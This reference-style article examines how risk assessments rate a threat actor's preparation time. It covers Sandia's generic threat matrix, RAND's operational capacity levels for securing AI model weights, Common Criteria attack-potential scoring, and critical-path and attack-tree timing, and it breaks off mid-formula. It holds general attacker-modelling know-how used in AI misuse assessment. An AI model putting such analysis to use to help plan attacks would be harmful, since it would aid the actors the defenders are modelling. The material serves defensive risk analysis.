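# Preparation time as an attribute of threat actors in risk assessment

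## What an actor's time horizon is

Preparation time is the calendar time an operation needs from the decision to act until it is ready to carry out. Security planners, intelligence analysts and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) developers try to judge who might do serious harm and how. They usually describe these people by their number, skill, money and access to places or materials. Some also estimate how long they would keep working on an attack before running out of patience, funds or opportunity. An attack can take days or years to prepare, so someone willing to work on it for only two weeks has far fewer options than someone willing to work on it for five years.

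A threat actor is a person, group or state able and willing to cause deliberate harm. Security writers often shorten this to "threat". *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, uses "threat" to mean a malevolent individual or organisation with a specific goal and some capability and intention to pursue it.

A threat profile describes an actor, the sequence of tasks it must complete and the harm that could follow. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks AI developers to also include how far a model's abilities bear on each task. Completing the tasks takes time, and an AI system may help with only some of them.

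Few published profiles give a figure for the attacker's time. For a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. The company Magic described an attacker who has the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, takes three months and spends $1 million on computing. Most of the other policies either used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" or did not describe the attacker.

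### Horizon, preparation time and window

An actor's time horizon is the longest period it is willing and able to give to preparing one operation. Willingness depends on patience and conviction, while ability depends on savings, jobs, visas, the loyalty of helpers and deadlines set by others. NIST lists "available time and operational constraints" among the dimensions of an actor's capability, and includes both self-imposed and external pressures. A group that insists on striking on an anniversary four months away has a horizon of four months, however patient its members are.

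The horizon applies to a single operation. Duggan and colleagues distinguish an actor's goal, such as the overthrow of a ruling party, from an objective, a task such as a specific attack. An armed movement can pursue its goal for thirty years and never spend more than a few months preparing any one attack.

Zhang defines the term a little differently, as the duration over which an actor pursues a harmful objective, including preparatory work. That definition measures how long the actor actually works, whereas the horizon as defined here is the longest it would be willing to work. The difference matters when analysts try to infer horizons from past cases. A cell that struck after three months had a horizon of at least three months, but it might have been willing to work for three years.

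Preparation time depends on the operation and on who attempts it. A trained team with its own workshop will usually finish the same tasks faster than a beginner. So a figure like "nine months" always depends on an assumption about the actor, even when that assumption is unstated.

The evaluation window is the period for which a risk assessment is meant to hold, and the assessor chooses it. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, has outlined the method in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). According to that outline, *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, organisations determine how long the results of an assessment can legitimately inform their decisions, and the period usually follows from the assessment's purpose.

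Windows can be very short. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical AI developer that forecasts risk one month ahead. The month represents the time the developer would need to notice and correct a problem. Because the developer keeps repeating its tests, the window moves forward, and a later forecast covers an operation that would end after this month's.

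That arrangement works only while the developer can still change or withdraw the system. Zhang focuses mainly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. The developer cannot recall those copies, so an assessment made before release has to remain valid for much longer.

Evaluators also report a "time horizon" for AI models, but there the term means the length of the tasks a model can complete, usually measured by how long a skilled person would take to do them.

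### What preparation includes

Preparation runs through seven phases: decision, planning, recruitment, acquisition, building, testing and deployment. An invented operation that takes nine months might divide up like this:

- The decision to act starts the clock.
- Planning takes one month. The actor picks a target and a method and works out what it lacks.
- Recruitment takes another month, spent finding people with the missing skills and deciding whether to trust them.
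- Acquisition takes three months and covers money, premises, equipment, materials and any access the plan depends on.
- Building takes two months. The product may be a physical device or a piece of software.
- Testing takes six weeks, including repairs.
- Deployment takes the last two weeks, in which the actor moves people and equipment into position.

An actor's time horizon excludes the time the attack itself takes. Duggan and colleagues also measure time only up to the attack's execution.

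Real operations don't always follow the order of this list. An actor can start buying equipment while it is still recruiting, and a failed test sends it back to building. It is also hard to identify when preparation starts. Schooling and years of drifting towards violence come before the decision to act, so they don't count towards preparation time. If a trained specialist and a complete beginner decide on the same day, their preparation time starts that day for both, although the beginner has much more work to do.

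Calendar time also differs from person-time, which is the total labour an operation takes. Ten people working for three months put in thirty person-months. If one person could do all of that work alone, it would take two and a half years full time, or ten years at a quarter of full time. But adding people can't shorten every step. Thirty people couldn't finish in one month if they all had to wait six weeks for a delivery.

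Loose wording can hide whether an assessor means calendar time or person-time. One phrase that Zhang collected, from Meta's 2026 policy on cyber attacks, describes something that "would take human expert teams one month or more, on average, to find". A month's work by a team of six is six person-months, so someone who read the phrase as a single expert's month would picture a much smaller effort. Horizons and windows are both periods of calendar time, so preparation time has to be in calendar time too before anyone compares it with them.

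### Three actors and one operation

The basic test has two parts. An operation is plausible within a window only if its preparation time fits the actor's horizon and it can end before the window closes. Write P for the preparation time, H for the horizon, W for the length of the window, and s for the date on which preparation starts, counted from the day the window opens. The conditions are then:

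P ≤ H and s + P ≤ W

Passing this test doesn't make an operation likely. The actor still needs the skill, money and access, and it has to avoid discovery.

Suppose three invented actors are considering the nine-month operation above. An impulsive individual will give it two weeks, a small group a year, and a state service ten years. For simplicity, we assume that the work would take each of them nine months and that none of them starts before the window opens.

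| Actor | Horizon | Assessed over six months | Assessed over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive individual | Two weeks | Not plausible: gives up too early | Not plausible: gives up too early |
| Small group | One year | Not plausible: ready three months too late | Plausible if work starts in the first fifteen months |
| State service | Ten years | Not plausible: ready three months too late | Plausible if work starts in the first fifteen months |

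The six-month assessment excludes all three actors, but for different reasons. The individual is excluded because of his own characteristics, and a longer window wouldn't change that. The group and the state service are excluded only because the assessment stops at six months, and they are no less dangerous than they were under the two-year assessment. A reader who sees only the verdict "not plausible" can't tell these cases apart, which seems a good reason for assessors to state the window next to the verdict.

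A nine-month operation doesn't use the state service's extra nine years, but they would help if something went wrong. If a failed test added four months, preparation would take thirteen months, and the group would pass its limit and give up while the state service carried on. The extra years also allow longer projects. Of these three actors, only the state service could take on an operation that needs six years, although neither window would include one that began on opening day.

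The six-month result depends on the assumption about start dates. If the group had already been working for four months when the window opened, it would be ready in month five of the six. A six-month assessment can therefore rule out new nine-month operations but not those already under way, and how many it misses depends on how start dates are spread over time.

The yes-or-no test is also a simplification because preparation rarely has one fixed length and actors of the same type differ in patience. Clymer and colleagues replace both numbers with curves. Their "time-cost" curve relates the time a novice spends on an attempt to the probability that it succeeds, and their "willingness to pay" distribution describes how long different novices will spend. Combining the two gives a probability of success across the whole population.

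Some made-up figures show how this works. Out of 100 people who begin an attempt, suppose 70 will spend one month on it, 20 will spend six months and 10 will spend a year. Suppose the chance of success is zero after one month, 5% after six months and 30% after a year. The expected number of successes is then:

(70 × 0) + (20 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.30) = 4

Three of those four come from the ten most patient people. Because the curve rises so steeply, an error about this patient minority would distort the estimate more than an error about everybody else. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, which excludes the least patient people, including the impulsive individual in the table.

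### Why time is separate from skill and money

Skill and money mostly change how long an operation takes, because a skilled actor makes fewer mistakes and a rich one can buy what a poor one has to make. Patience changes how long the actor will keep going. The basic test compares these two lengths of time, so an assessor who has combined skill, money and patience into a single "capability" score can't apply it.

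An actor with less money can plausibly have a longer time horizon. Zhang sketches two profiles that look broadly similar in overall capability. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has less than $1,000 and is willing to spend one to six months. The other is a criminal gang of five with between $50,000 and $1 million, good technical command of AI tools and a time horizon of a week at most. Neither would complete the nine-month operation. If some form of help cut it to five months, the researcher might complete it, but the gang still wouldn't. Zhang points out that calling both "moderately capable" would hide this difference.

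A patient actor can also have very little skill. One of Duggan and colleagues' eight standard profiles is a group of tens of people with low technical knowledge who can spend months or years on an attack.

In real people, the attributes affect one another. Money gives an actor more time, because someone with savings can give up a job and a state can pay salaries for a decade. Time can also increase skill. Zhang notes that a longer horizon lets an actor build up knowledge, scout a target, wait for good conditions and learn from failed attempts, so a patient beginner may become skilled. An assessor who records only the actor's skill on the first day will underrate that person, and the error is likely to grow with the horizon.

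## How threat scales rate time alongside people, skill and access

Published threat scales measure time in two ways. Some rate the actor and record how long that actor could spend on preparation, which is an estimate of H in the notation of the basic test. Others rate the attack and record how long the work would take, which is an estimate of something close to P. A high H is bad for a defender and a high P is usually good, so anyone who confuses the two can mistake a sign of higher risk for a sign of lower risk.

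### Sandia's generic threat matrix

Duggan and colleagues built their matrix because US agencies kept most of what they knew about serious attackers classified, and the companies that run power grids and other infrastructure mostly couldn't see it. With a shared scale, an agency could tell a utility to prepare for a level 3 threat without naming anyone, and the utility could look up what level 3 actors can do.

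The matrix describes an actor by six attributes. Intensity, stealth and time make up the "commitment" family, which covers how far the actor will go to achieve its goal. Technical personnel, knowledge and access make up the "resources" family.

- Intensity is what the actor will risk, up to prison or death.
- Stealth is how well it can hide its plans and its organisation.
- Time is how long it can spend planning, developing and deploying an attack.
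- Technical personnel counts only the people who can build and deploy the weapon.
- Knowledge covers computer systems and physical systems separately, and excludes skills bought from outside.
- Access is the ability to get a member inside a restricted system.

The 2007 scale does not list funding as an attribute, although an earlier version, *Generic Threat Profiles* (Duggan, 2005), had a column for it. The 2007 version treats funding as a "multiplier" because currencies change in value and a sum of money is hard to translate into capability. A multiplier can strengthen an actor's attributes without changing the actor's level.

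Time has four bands, each with a short gloss:

- Days to weeks: several days, up to a few weeks.
- Weeks to months: several months.
- Months to years: several years.
- Years to decades: "many, many years".

The boundaries between the bands are imprecise. The small group in the earlier example has a horizon of one year, which is longer than "several months" but shorter than "several years", so two analysts could reasonably place it in different bands.

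Duggan and colleagues then combined the attributes into eight standard profiles, running from the most capable to the least:

| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical personnel | Cyber knowledge | Physical knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Years to decades | Tens of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
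| 3 | High | High | Months to years | Tens of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

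"Tens of tens" means several small groups that have only limited contact with one another.

Level 7 is the patient but unskilled group mentioned earlier. It has more time than levels 4, 5 and 6, yet it ranks below all of them. Duggan's 2005 version had six categories and no such profile. In that version, time fell from decades to weeks, without ever rising, as the categories became less capable. Level 7 makes it harder to treat patience as one more sign of general strength, as an analyst using the 2005 version could have done.

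The matrix has only eight rows, and Duggan and colleagues tell analysts to put an actor that fits none of them into the most similar one. That rule can badly distort the estimate of time. A lone attacker might have medium intensity, stealth and knowledge, low access, and several years to spend. He differs from level 6 only in time, but from level 7 in three attributes. The rule therefore makes him a level 6, and anyone who receives only that number will look up "weeks to months" and wrongly conclude that a two-year operation is beyond him.

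A group that learns can also end up equally close to two levels. Suppose a level 7 group uses its years to reach medium knowledge of both kinds. It now differs from level 7 in two attributes and from level 6 in two others. Duggan and colleagues say they spaced the levels to prevent such ties, but when neighbouring levels differ in four attributes, a group can always match one level on two of them and the other level on the remaining two. Here the choice of level also determines whether the group appears to have months or years.

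Sandia kept the matrix in its later work for the US Department of Homeland Security, which was assessing the networks of civilian agencies. Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012) reprinted the eight levels unchanged in *Cyber Threat Metrics*. They conceded that the levels contain none of the "high-low mixes" that a rival method from the MITRE Corporation allows, such as an adversary with high capability and low intent. They argued that choosing the closest of a few profiles is much easier for an analyst and usually gives an adequate result. That seems fair for a general ranking of threats, but it is less convincing for time, because a shift of one band can reverse the result of the P ≤ H test. An agency that sends a level number could avoid most of this problem by sending the time band with it.

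### Whether time is independent of the other attributes

In their 2007 report, Duggan and colleagues say that no two of their attributes inherently depend on each other. They support this with the work of another Sandia team, which studied attacks on cargo shipments using attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal down into the actions that would achieve it. An analyst then checks each action against what the actor can do. Duggan and colleagues say the exercise showed that the attributes covered everything relevant and were "mutually independent", but they give no data from it.

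Several remarks elsewhere in the same report, however, suggest that time depends on skill and staff. The report states that greater knowledge lets an actor pursue its goal "with fewer resources and in less time" and that more technical staff speed up design and development.

Most of this conflict disappears if the time attribute records only the actor's horizon, because skill and staff shorten preparation time without changing the horizon. Sandia has not always kept the two separate. In 2005 Duggan defined time as the total an organisation "can tolerate", which is a horizon, but he described the "months" band in terms of the time "necessary", which is a property of the work. Sandia's *Analyze Risk Associated with the Target Metrics* (2008), a set of training slides for teams that simulate attackers, uses the time an adversary has "available", which is again a horizon.

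Duggan and colleagues note that fast-moving technology can limit an actor's time, because it calls for up-to-date knowledge and quick use. Suppose a group is willing to spend five years preparing an attack on one piece of software, but the owner replaces that software every eighteen months. Only eighteen months of the group's time are useful. The time an actor can use therefore depends on the target as well as the actor, so the same actor may need one time rating for attacks on software and a longer one for attacks on a dam.

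Another difficulty is that attributes with separate definitions can still occur together. The paper lists patterns of this kind, such as that actors with more technical personnel "will necessarily have greater Intensity, Knowledge, and Access". Its table contains a counterexample, since level 7 has tens of people but less knowledge than level 6, which has only a few people. Still, some link between size and skill is plausible, and states probably account for many of the actors that have both skill and patience.

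Estimating how many actors have both skill and patience requires knowing how often the two occur together. Suppose 10% of actors are highly skilled and 10% can wait for years. If the two were statistically independent, 1% of actors would have both. If the same organisations had both, the figure would be 10%. The matrix supports treating skill and patience as separate attributes, but it gives no grounds for multiplying their frequencies.

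The evidence behind the time ratings is also thin. Duggan and colleagues tested the matrix on three sets of incidents, and only one of the discussions mentions preparation time. For the 2007 cyber attacks on Estonia, they inferred the attackers' intensity, stealth, knowledge, access and staff from news reports, and concluded that a level 1, 2 or 3 actor could have been responsible. All three levels have a time rating of at least "months to years", so this conclusion implies that the attackers could spend a long time preparing, without any evidence of how long they took. Duggan and colleagues do warn that the analysis assumes a single organisation was behind the attacks.

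Mateski and colleagues proposed that analysts estimate attributes more systematically, using incident records. For time, they suggested noting when the activity began, when it was last seen and when the victim detected it. Those dates are useful, but they tend to understate preparation time, because the first visible activity usually comes after the attackers have planned and often after they have built what they need.

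### RAND's operational capacity levels

The research organisation RAND uses a scale that combines people, time and money more tightly. RAND (2024) developed it for *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on how AI companies could stop thieves from copying the learned parameters of their models. It has five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, and RAND defines each by comparison with a benchmark operation:

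| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, insiders |
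| OC4 | 100, from several professions | One year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The categories rate operations, so one organisation can appear in several of them. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that only a handful of operations ever reach OC5. A state may spend a year on a routine target and five years on a more important one.

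The durations help describe an amount of effort. An operation belongs in OC3 if it is roughly comparable to, or weaker than, what ten professionals could do in several months with $1 million. An assessor who takes "several months" as the longest a criminal group would keep trying is adding their own assumption.

The durations also leave out earlier work. The "years" in the OC5 definition are in addition to the time a state has spent developing the infrastructure and access its operations draw on, which it has done "over decades". According to RAND, states build tools once and use them many times, so one more attack costs them far less than the whole effort from the beginning. The same should apply to time, since a state that already has the tools, the staff and a foothold could finish in weeks what would take a newcomer years.

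People, time and money all rise together on this scale. RAND made each category include the capacities of those below it so that companies and policymakers could match a single scale to levels of security. As a result, an actor with little money but plenty of time doesn't fit neatly into any category. Zhang's radicalised researcher, with less than $1,000 and up to six months, would be OC1 by budget and OC3 by time. RAND acknowledges that the single scale is a simplification, and advises readers to choose the category that fits best and adjust their defences where the actor differs from it.

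Insiders, such as a senior researcher at the company, are a large exception within OC3. They may have far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate, but they start with access. RAND put the two together because defending against them takes a similar level of investment. A company can therefore use the category to estimate roughly how much to spend on defence, but not to determine whether an attacker would need six months to gain access or already has it.

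*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale to a different target, the techniques and know-how that improve AI models. It keeps the five definitions, including every duration and budget, but expands the catalogue of theft methods from 38 to 44 and defines a new set of security levels to match.

These two reports show why an actor's time and an attack's time need separate estimates. Both give an OC1 operation several days, but an actor can accomplish more in that time when the target is an idea. The parameters of a leading model can fill terabytes, and a thief has to get them out of a guarded system, while a technique may fit into a short conversation or be visible on somebody's screen. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged several routes feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords and risks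 from former employees.

### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, such as smart cards and firewalls. An independent laboratory examines a product for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. The standard's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out how evaluators should do this.

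Evaluators need some way to decide how serious a weakness is, and for this they estimate "attack potential", the effort that an attacker would have to put in. They don't begin with a particular actor. They begin with a possible attack and work out what anyone would need in order to carry it out, using five factors:

- Elapsed time is the time needed to find the weakness, develop a method and carry out the attack.
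- Expertise is the level of skill required.
- Knowledge of the target is how far the attacker depends on information that the developer keeps restricted.
- Window of opportunity is how much access to the product the attack requires.
- Equipment ranges from ordinary tools to machines made for the purpose.

Each factor earns points, and the evaluator adds them up. The 2017 edition of the methodology, version 3.1 revision 5, gives elapsed time these values:

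| Elapsed time | Points |
|---|---|
| Up to one day | 0 |
| Up to one week | 1 |
| Up to two weeks | 2 |
| Up to one month | 4 |
| Up to two months | 7 |
| Up to three months | 10 |
| Up to four months | 13 |
| Up to five months | 15 |
| Up to six months | 17 |
| More than six months | 19 |

The other four factors have fewer steps:

| Factor | Points at each step |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
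| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

In that edition, a total of 0 to 9 means the attack requires "Basic" potential, 10 to 13 "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 "Moderate", 20 to 24 "High", and 25 or more "Beyond High".

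Evaluators have to check which table applies to their product. The 2022 edition has succeeded the 2017 one, and the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects it. Some kinds of product also have their own guidance. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, includes elapsed time among its factors and lists access to samples of the device as a sixth.

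### One attack scored at two weeks and at five months

Take an abstract attack that needs one expert, public information, easy access to the product and standard equipment. Only the time differs between the two versions:

| Factor | Two-week version | Five-month version |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 2 | 15 |
| Expertise: expert | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target: public | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity: easy | 1 | 1 |
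| Equipment: standard | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 22 |
| Attack potential required | Basic | High |

Time alone moves the attack up three ratings, past Enhanced-Basic and Moderate. A product that an expert can break in two weeks fails to resist even attackers with Basic potential, but one that takes the same expert five months can still count as resistant to attackers with Moderate potential, provided that nobody finds an easier way in.

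Elapsed time can contribute up to 19 points, more than any other factor, compared with 11 for knowledge of the target and 8 for expertise. But the score stops rising after six months, so a seven-month attack and a seven-year attack both get 19 points. The time score therefore can't be used to distinguish the longest projects, which only a state would attempt, from those that a determined hobbyist might finish.

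The example also holds access constant. In the 2017 edition, "easy" access means less than a day with the product, so the expert in the five-month version must be doing nearly all the work away from it. If the attack needed a month or more of access, the window of opportunity would become "difficult" and the total would rise to 31. A long attack can therefore earn points for both the time it takes and the access it needs.

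Sometimes the window is too short for an attack to succeed. In the methodology's example, the owner changes a secret key every week and the attack needs two weeks, so it fails however patient the attacker is and whatever the other scores are. Duggan and colleagues describe the same limit for fast-moving technology.

The points depend little on the number of people. Several proficient attackers score as "proficient", and "multiple experts" applies when an attack needs expertise in different fields. But a bigger team might finish some attacks sooner, which would lower the score for elapsed time.

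### When a long attack meets a patient actor

The three scales cover different stretches of time. The table below matches RAND's durations with the nearest Sandia band and the points an attack of that length would receive in the 2017 edition.

| Duration | RAND category | Nearest Sandia band | Common Criteria points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several days | OC1 | Days to weeks | 1 |
| Several weeks | OC2 | Days to weeks | 4 to 7 |
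| Several months | OC3 | Weeks to months | 10 to 17 |
| One year | OC4 | Months to years | 19 |
| Many years | OC5 | Years to decades | 19 |

Common Criteria divides the first six months more finely than Sandia, which has only two bands for that period. Common Criteria makes no distinctions after six months, while Sandia still separates several years from decades. The elapsed-time score would therefore be no help to an assessor interested in a five-year project, and the Sandia matrix would be little help in comparing three weeks with five.

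The scales also combine time with other attributes in different ways. Sandia's bands are ordinal, so "months to years" is longer than "weeks to months", but users don't subtract one band from another or trade one for a unit of skill. Common Criteria scores time and skill in points that can be added together. Extending an attack from two months to three adds three points, as does requiring a proficient attacker instead of a layman. Mateski and colleagues cite the security specialist Andrew Jaquith's warning that subjective scores remain functionally equivalent to ratings even when they are turned into numerals. Elapsed time is a real quantity, measured in days or months, but the number of points assigned to it is a judgement.

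Those values may be reasonable for attackers in general. Most people will abandon a project that takes five months, and each additional month gives the developer another chance to fix the weakness. Evaluators usually can't know who will attack a product, so they need a figure that holds across many possible attackers. The values can be badly wrong for a particular actor, because a salaried team in a state service can spend a month on an attack much more easily than somebody with a job and a family.

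In an extreme case, a layman could carry out an attack with public information, easy access and standard equipment, but only after more than six months of tedious work. The attack scores 19 points for time and 1 for access, and the total of 20 means that it requires "High" potential. A level 7 group on Sandia's matrix, which is second from the bottom, has tens of people, little knowledge and several years available. Such a group has everything the attack requires, but an assessor who saw only the summary labels, a low-level threat and a high-potential attack, would probably conclude, wrongly, that the product was safe.

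The time points shouldn't count as protection against an actor who can easily wait. Without them, the five-month example scores 7 points, which is in the Basic range. This subtraction isn't part of the Common Criteria method and the result isn't a valid rating, but it shows how much of the apparent difficulty was waiting.

It is safer to compare what an attack requires with what an adversary has, one attribute at a time. Sandia's training slides describe how a team models an attack scenario, works out which capabilities it requires, and compares them with those of each adversary. Mateski and colleagues later applied this procedure to whole sets of scenarios. In one invented example, level 1 actors could carry out nine of ten scenarios and level 8 actors could carry out three. The researchers also asked how much time each method of attack takes to plan, stage and execute, but they gave no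 figures.

Applied to the five-month attack that needs an expert in computer systems, the comparison gives results that no single ranking would predict:

- Level 8 has neither the time nor the skill.
- Level 7 has the time but not the skill.
- Levels 5 and 6 might have the time but also lack the skill, since their cyber knowledge is only medium.
- Level 4 has the skill and "several months", so it could probably finish.
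- Level 3 has enough of both.
- Level 2 could wait for decades, yet it has only medium cyber knowledge and would fall short.
- Level 1 has enough of both.

Level 4 passes and level 2 fails, although level 2 is more dangerous overall. Level 2's failure is also less certain than it looks, because Sandia counts only the knowledge inside the group, and a group with money and many years could hire an expert.

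## What determines how long preparation takes

Without records of similar attacks, an assessor can arrive at a preparation-time score such as "up to five months" by breaking the operation into steps, estimating how long each one takes and working out which steps have to wait for others.

### The critical path

Take an abstract project with five steps:

| Step | Duration | Can begin after |
|---|---|---|
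| Planning | 4 weeks | The decision to act |
| Acquisition | 8 weeks | Planning |
| Training | 6 weeks | Planning |
| Building | 10 weeks per attempt | Acquisition and training |
| Testing | 4 weeks | A successful attempt at building |

Training runs in parallel with acquisition. If the first attempt at building succeeds, the project takes 4 + 8 + 10 + 4 = 26 weeks, compared with 32 weeks if the team did all five steps one after another.

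Planning, acquisition, building and testing make up the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which sets the shortest possible duration. The idea comes from project management. *Ten Best Practices*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), includes a valid critical path among the marks of a reliable schedule. GAO also recommends calculating each step's "total float", the amount it can slip before the finish date moves. Training has two weeks of float here, so it can take eight weeks instead of six without delaying the project, but if it takes nine, the project finishes a week late. An obstacle to training therefore delays the actor less than an equal obstacle to acquisition.

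Some of the time on a critical path is waiting, which extra people can't shorten. For example, an eight-week acquisition might involve three days of work and a long wait for a supplier. Visas, permits and courses with fixed start dates cause similar waits.

Preparation can also be delayed where parallel steps meet. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* explains that the last step to finish determines when everything after it can start. If acquisition and training each have an independent 80% chance of finishing on time, building has only a 64% chance of starting on time. With five such steps, the chance would be 33%.

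### Failed attempts and the spread of durations

Now suppose each attempt at building has a 50% chance of success. The actor learns the result at the end of the ten weeks and can start again immediately.

| Attempts needed | Project finishes in week | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 50% |
| 2 | 36 | 75% |
| 3 | 46 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 56 | 93.75% |

The average number of attempts is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so the mean duration is 4 + 8 + (2 × 10) + 4 = 36 weeks.

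A single "typical duration" of 36 weeks would hide most of this variation. An actor with a 30-week horizon would finish in half of all cases, even though its horizon is six weeks shorter than the mean. An actor with 46 weeks, ten more than the mean, would still fail one time in eight. For a project like this, it is more useful to estimate the probability that P is no longer than H, which a single value of P doesn't provide.

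If the length of each step is uncertain, the total preparation time is uncertain too, even when no step fails. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* gives the example of a house that was due to be finished on 10 February, based on one fixed duration per task. When the analysts used a range of durations for the tasks instead, the chance of finishing by that date was about 7%, and the chance reached 70% only by 2 March.

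The numbers also depend on what the actor loses when an attempt fails. If each failed attempt used up the materials and the actor had no spares, it would have to repeat acquisition as well, and the mean would rise from 36 weeks to 44.

The assumption that every attempt has the same chance is more questionable. A team that learns from its mistakes should do better on the second attempt than on the first. But suppose half of all teams can build the product every time and the other half never can. First attempts would still succeed 50% of the time, but teams that hadn't finished by week 26 never would. An assessor who knows only the success rate of first attempts can't tell which of these situations applies, or how much an actor gains by trying again.

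### When people, money and skill buy time

If every step needs one person's full attention, a lone actor has to train before or after acquisition, and the project takes at least 32 weeks. A second person cuts that to 26 weeks. A third saves no more time, because the remaining steps must be done in order. If acquisition is mostly waiting, the lone actor can train in the meantime and finish almost as fast as the pair.

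*Minimal Schedule with Minimal Number of Agents in Attack-Defence Trees* (Arias, Petrucci and colleagues, 2021) turns this reasoning into an algorithm that finds the shortest possible duration of an attack and then the smallest team that can achieve it. In the model, team size affects how long an attack takes but not whether it is possible, since one person can do everything in sequence, though usually much more slowly. The model assumes that communication takes no time, which makes large teams seem faster than they would be.

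In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", a claim known as Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the work, and teaching them takes time from the people already doing it. The number of pairs who may need to talk also grows faster than the team, from 3 in a team of three to 45 in a team of ten. Brooks admitted that his law was a great oversimplification. It applies best to people who join late, and a project with enough staff from the start can divide the work more sensibly. A secret operation must also decide whether to trust late recruits before they can help.

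Money can shorten some waits. *Planning & Scheduling Excellence Guide (PASEG)*, an article from the project management consultancy Humphreys & Associates, describes a factory that cut a custom order from eight weeks to two for about ten times the usual price. If the actor in the example cut acquisition from eight weeks to two by paying more, the project would take 24 weeks instead of 26, because building would still have to wait for the six weeks of training. To save the full six weeks, the actor would also have to shorten training to two weeks.

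Money can shorten preparation more when it pays for simultaneous attempts. If two teams build in parallel, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds in the first ten weeks, and the project's mean duration falls from 36 weeks to about 29. These figures assume that the teams fail for unrelated reasons, and a second team adds nothing if both follow the same faulty plan.

Skill works mainly by reducing the number of failures. The table varies the chance that one attempt at building succeeds and keeps everything else the same:

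| Chance per attempt | Shortest duration | Mean duration | Chance of finishing within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26 weeks | 66 weeks | 49% |
| 50% | 26 weeks | 36 weeks | 87.5% |
| 80% | 26 weeks | 28.5 weeks | 99% |

The lucky beginner finishes in the same week as the expert, but beginners fail so often that their average preparation time is more than twice the expert's. In practice, an expert would probably also build faster and need less training, which would widen the gap.

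Beginners can't always catch up with experienced practitioners by reading. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who studied past weapons programmes, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that much of the necessary knowledge comes from hands-on experience. Practitioners learn to notice and correct small problems, often without being able to write down how. A new team with documents, equipment and a large budget can therefore still face months or years of trial and error. She also argued that this knowledge belongs partly to teams, so an expert who moves to a new workplace may lose some of it.

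Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that management affects how long preparation takes. Experienced people pass on what they know by working alongside others, which is harder when leaders keep groups apart for secrecy. An actor that divides its people into isolated cells for protection may therefore slow its own learning. Her evidence comes from a small number of programmes, in which poor management, secrecy and lack of experience often occurred together. It gives good reasons to expect delay, but not a reliable estimate of how many months each cause adds.

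### Attack trees with a time on each step

For operations with many steps and alternative routes, analysts can add durations to an attack tree, the kind of diagram Sandia used to break an attacker's goal into actions. According to *Attack Tree-based Threat Risk Analysis* (Ingoldsby, 2021), at least one intelligence agency probably used attack trees in the late 1980s, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier later popularised them.

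A basic tree has OR junctions, where the attacker needs any one of the branches, and AND junctions, where the attacker needs all of them. To calculate time, the tree also has to show which steps must follow one another, so researchers added a "sequential AND". *How hard can it be?* (2024) adds up the durations of sequential steps and uses the duration of the slowest step when steps run in parallel. At an OR junction, the minimum time is that of the fastest branch.

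Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2021), in *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming*, illustrate this with a bank robbery. The robbers must break in, open the safe and escape, in that order. They can cut the safe open, or they can get both the key and the combination, which they can do in parallel. With the durations in the example, the two routes take:

- Cutting: 1.00 + 0.67 + 0.20 = 1.87
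- Unlocking: 1.00 + max(0.50, 1.00) + 0.20 = 2.20

The minimum time is therefore 1.87. In general, if d(a) is the duration of step a, the time for an attack O and the minimum time for the whole tree are:

t(O) = the largest value of Σ d(a) over all chains of steps in O

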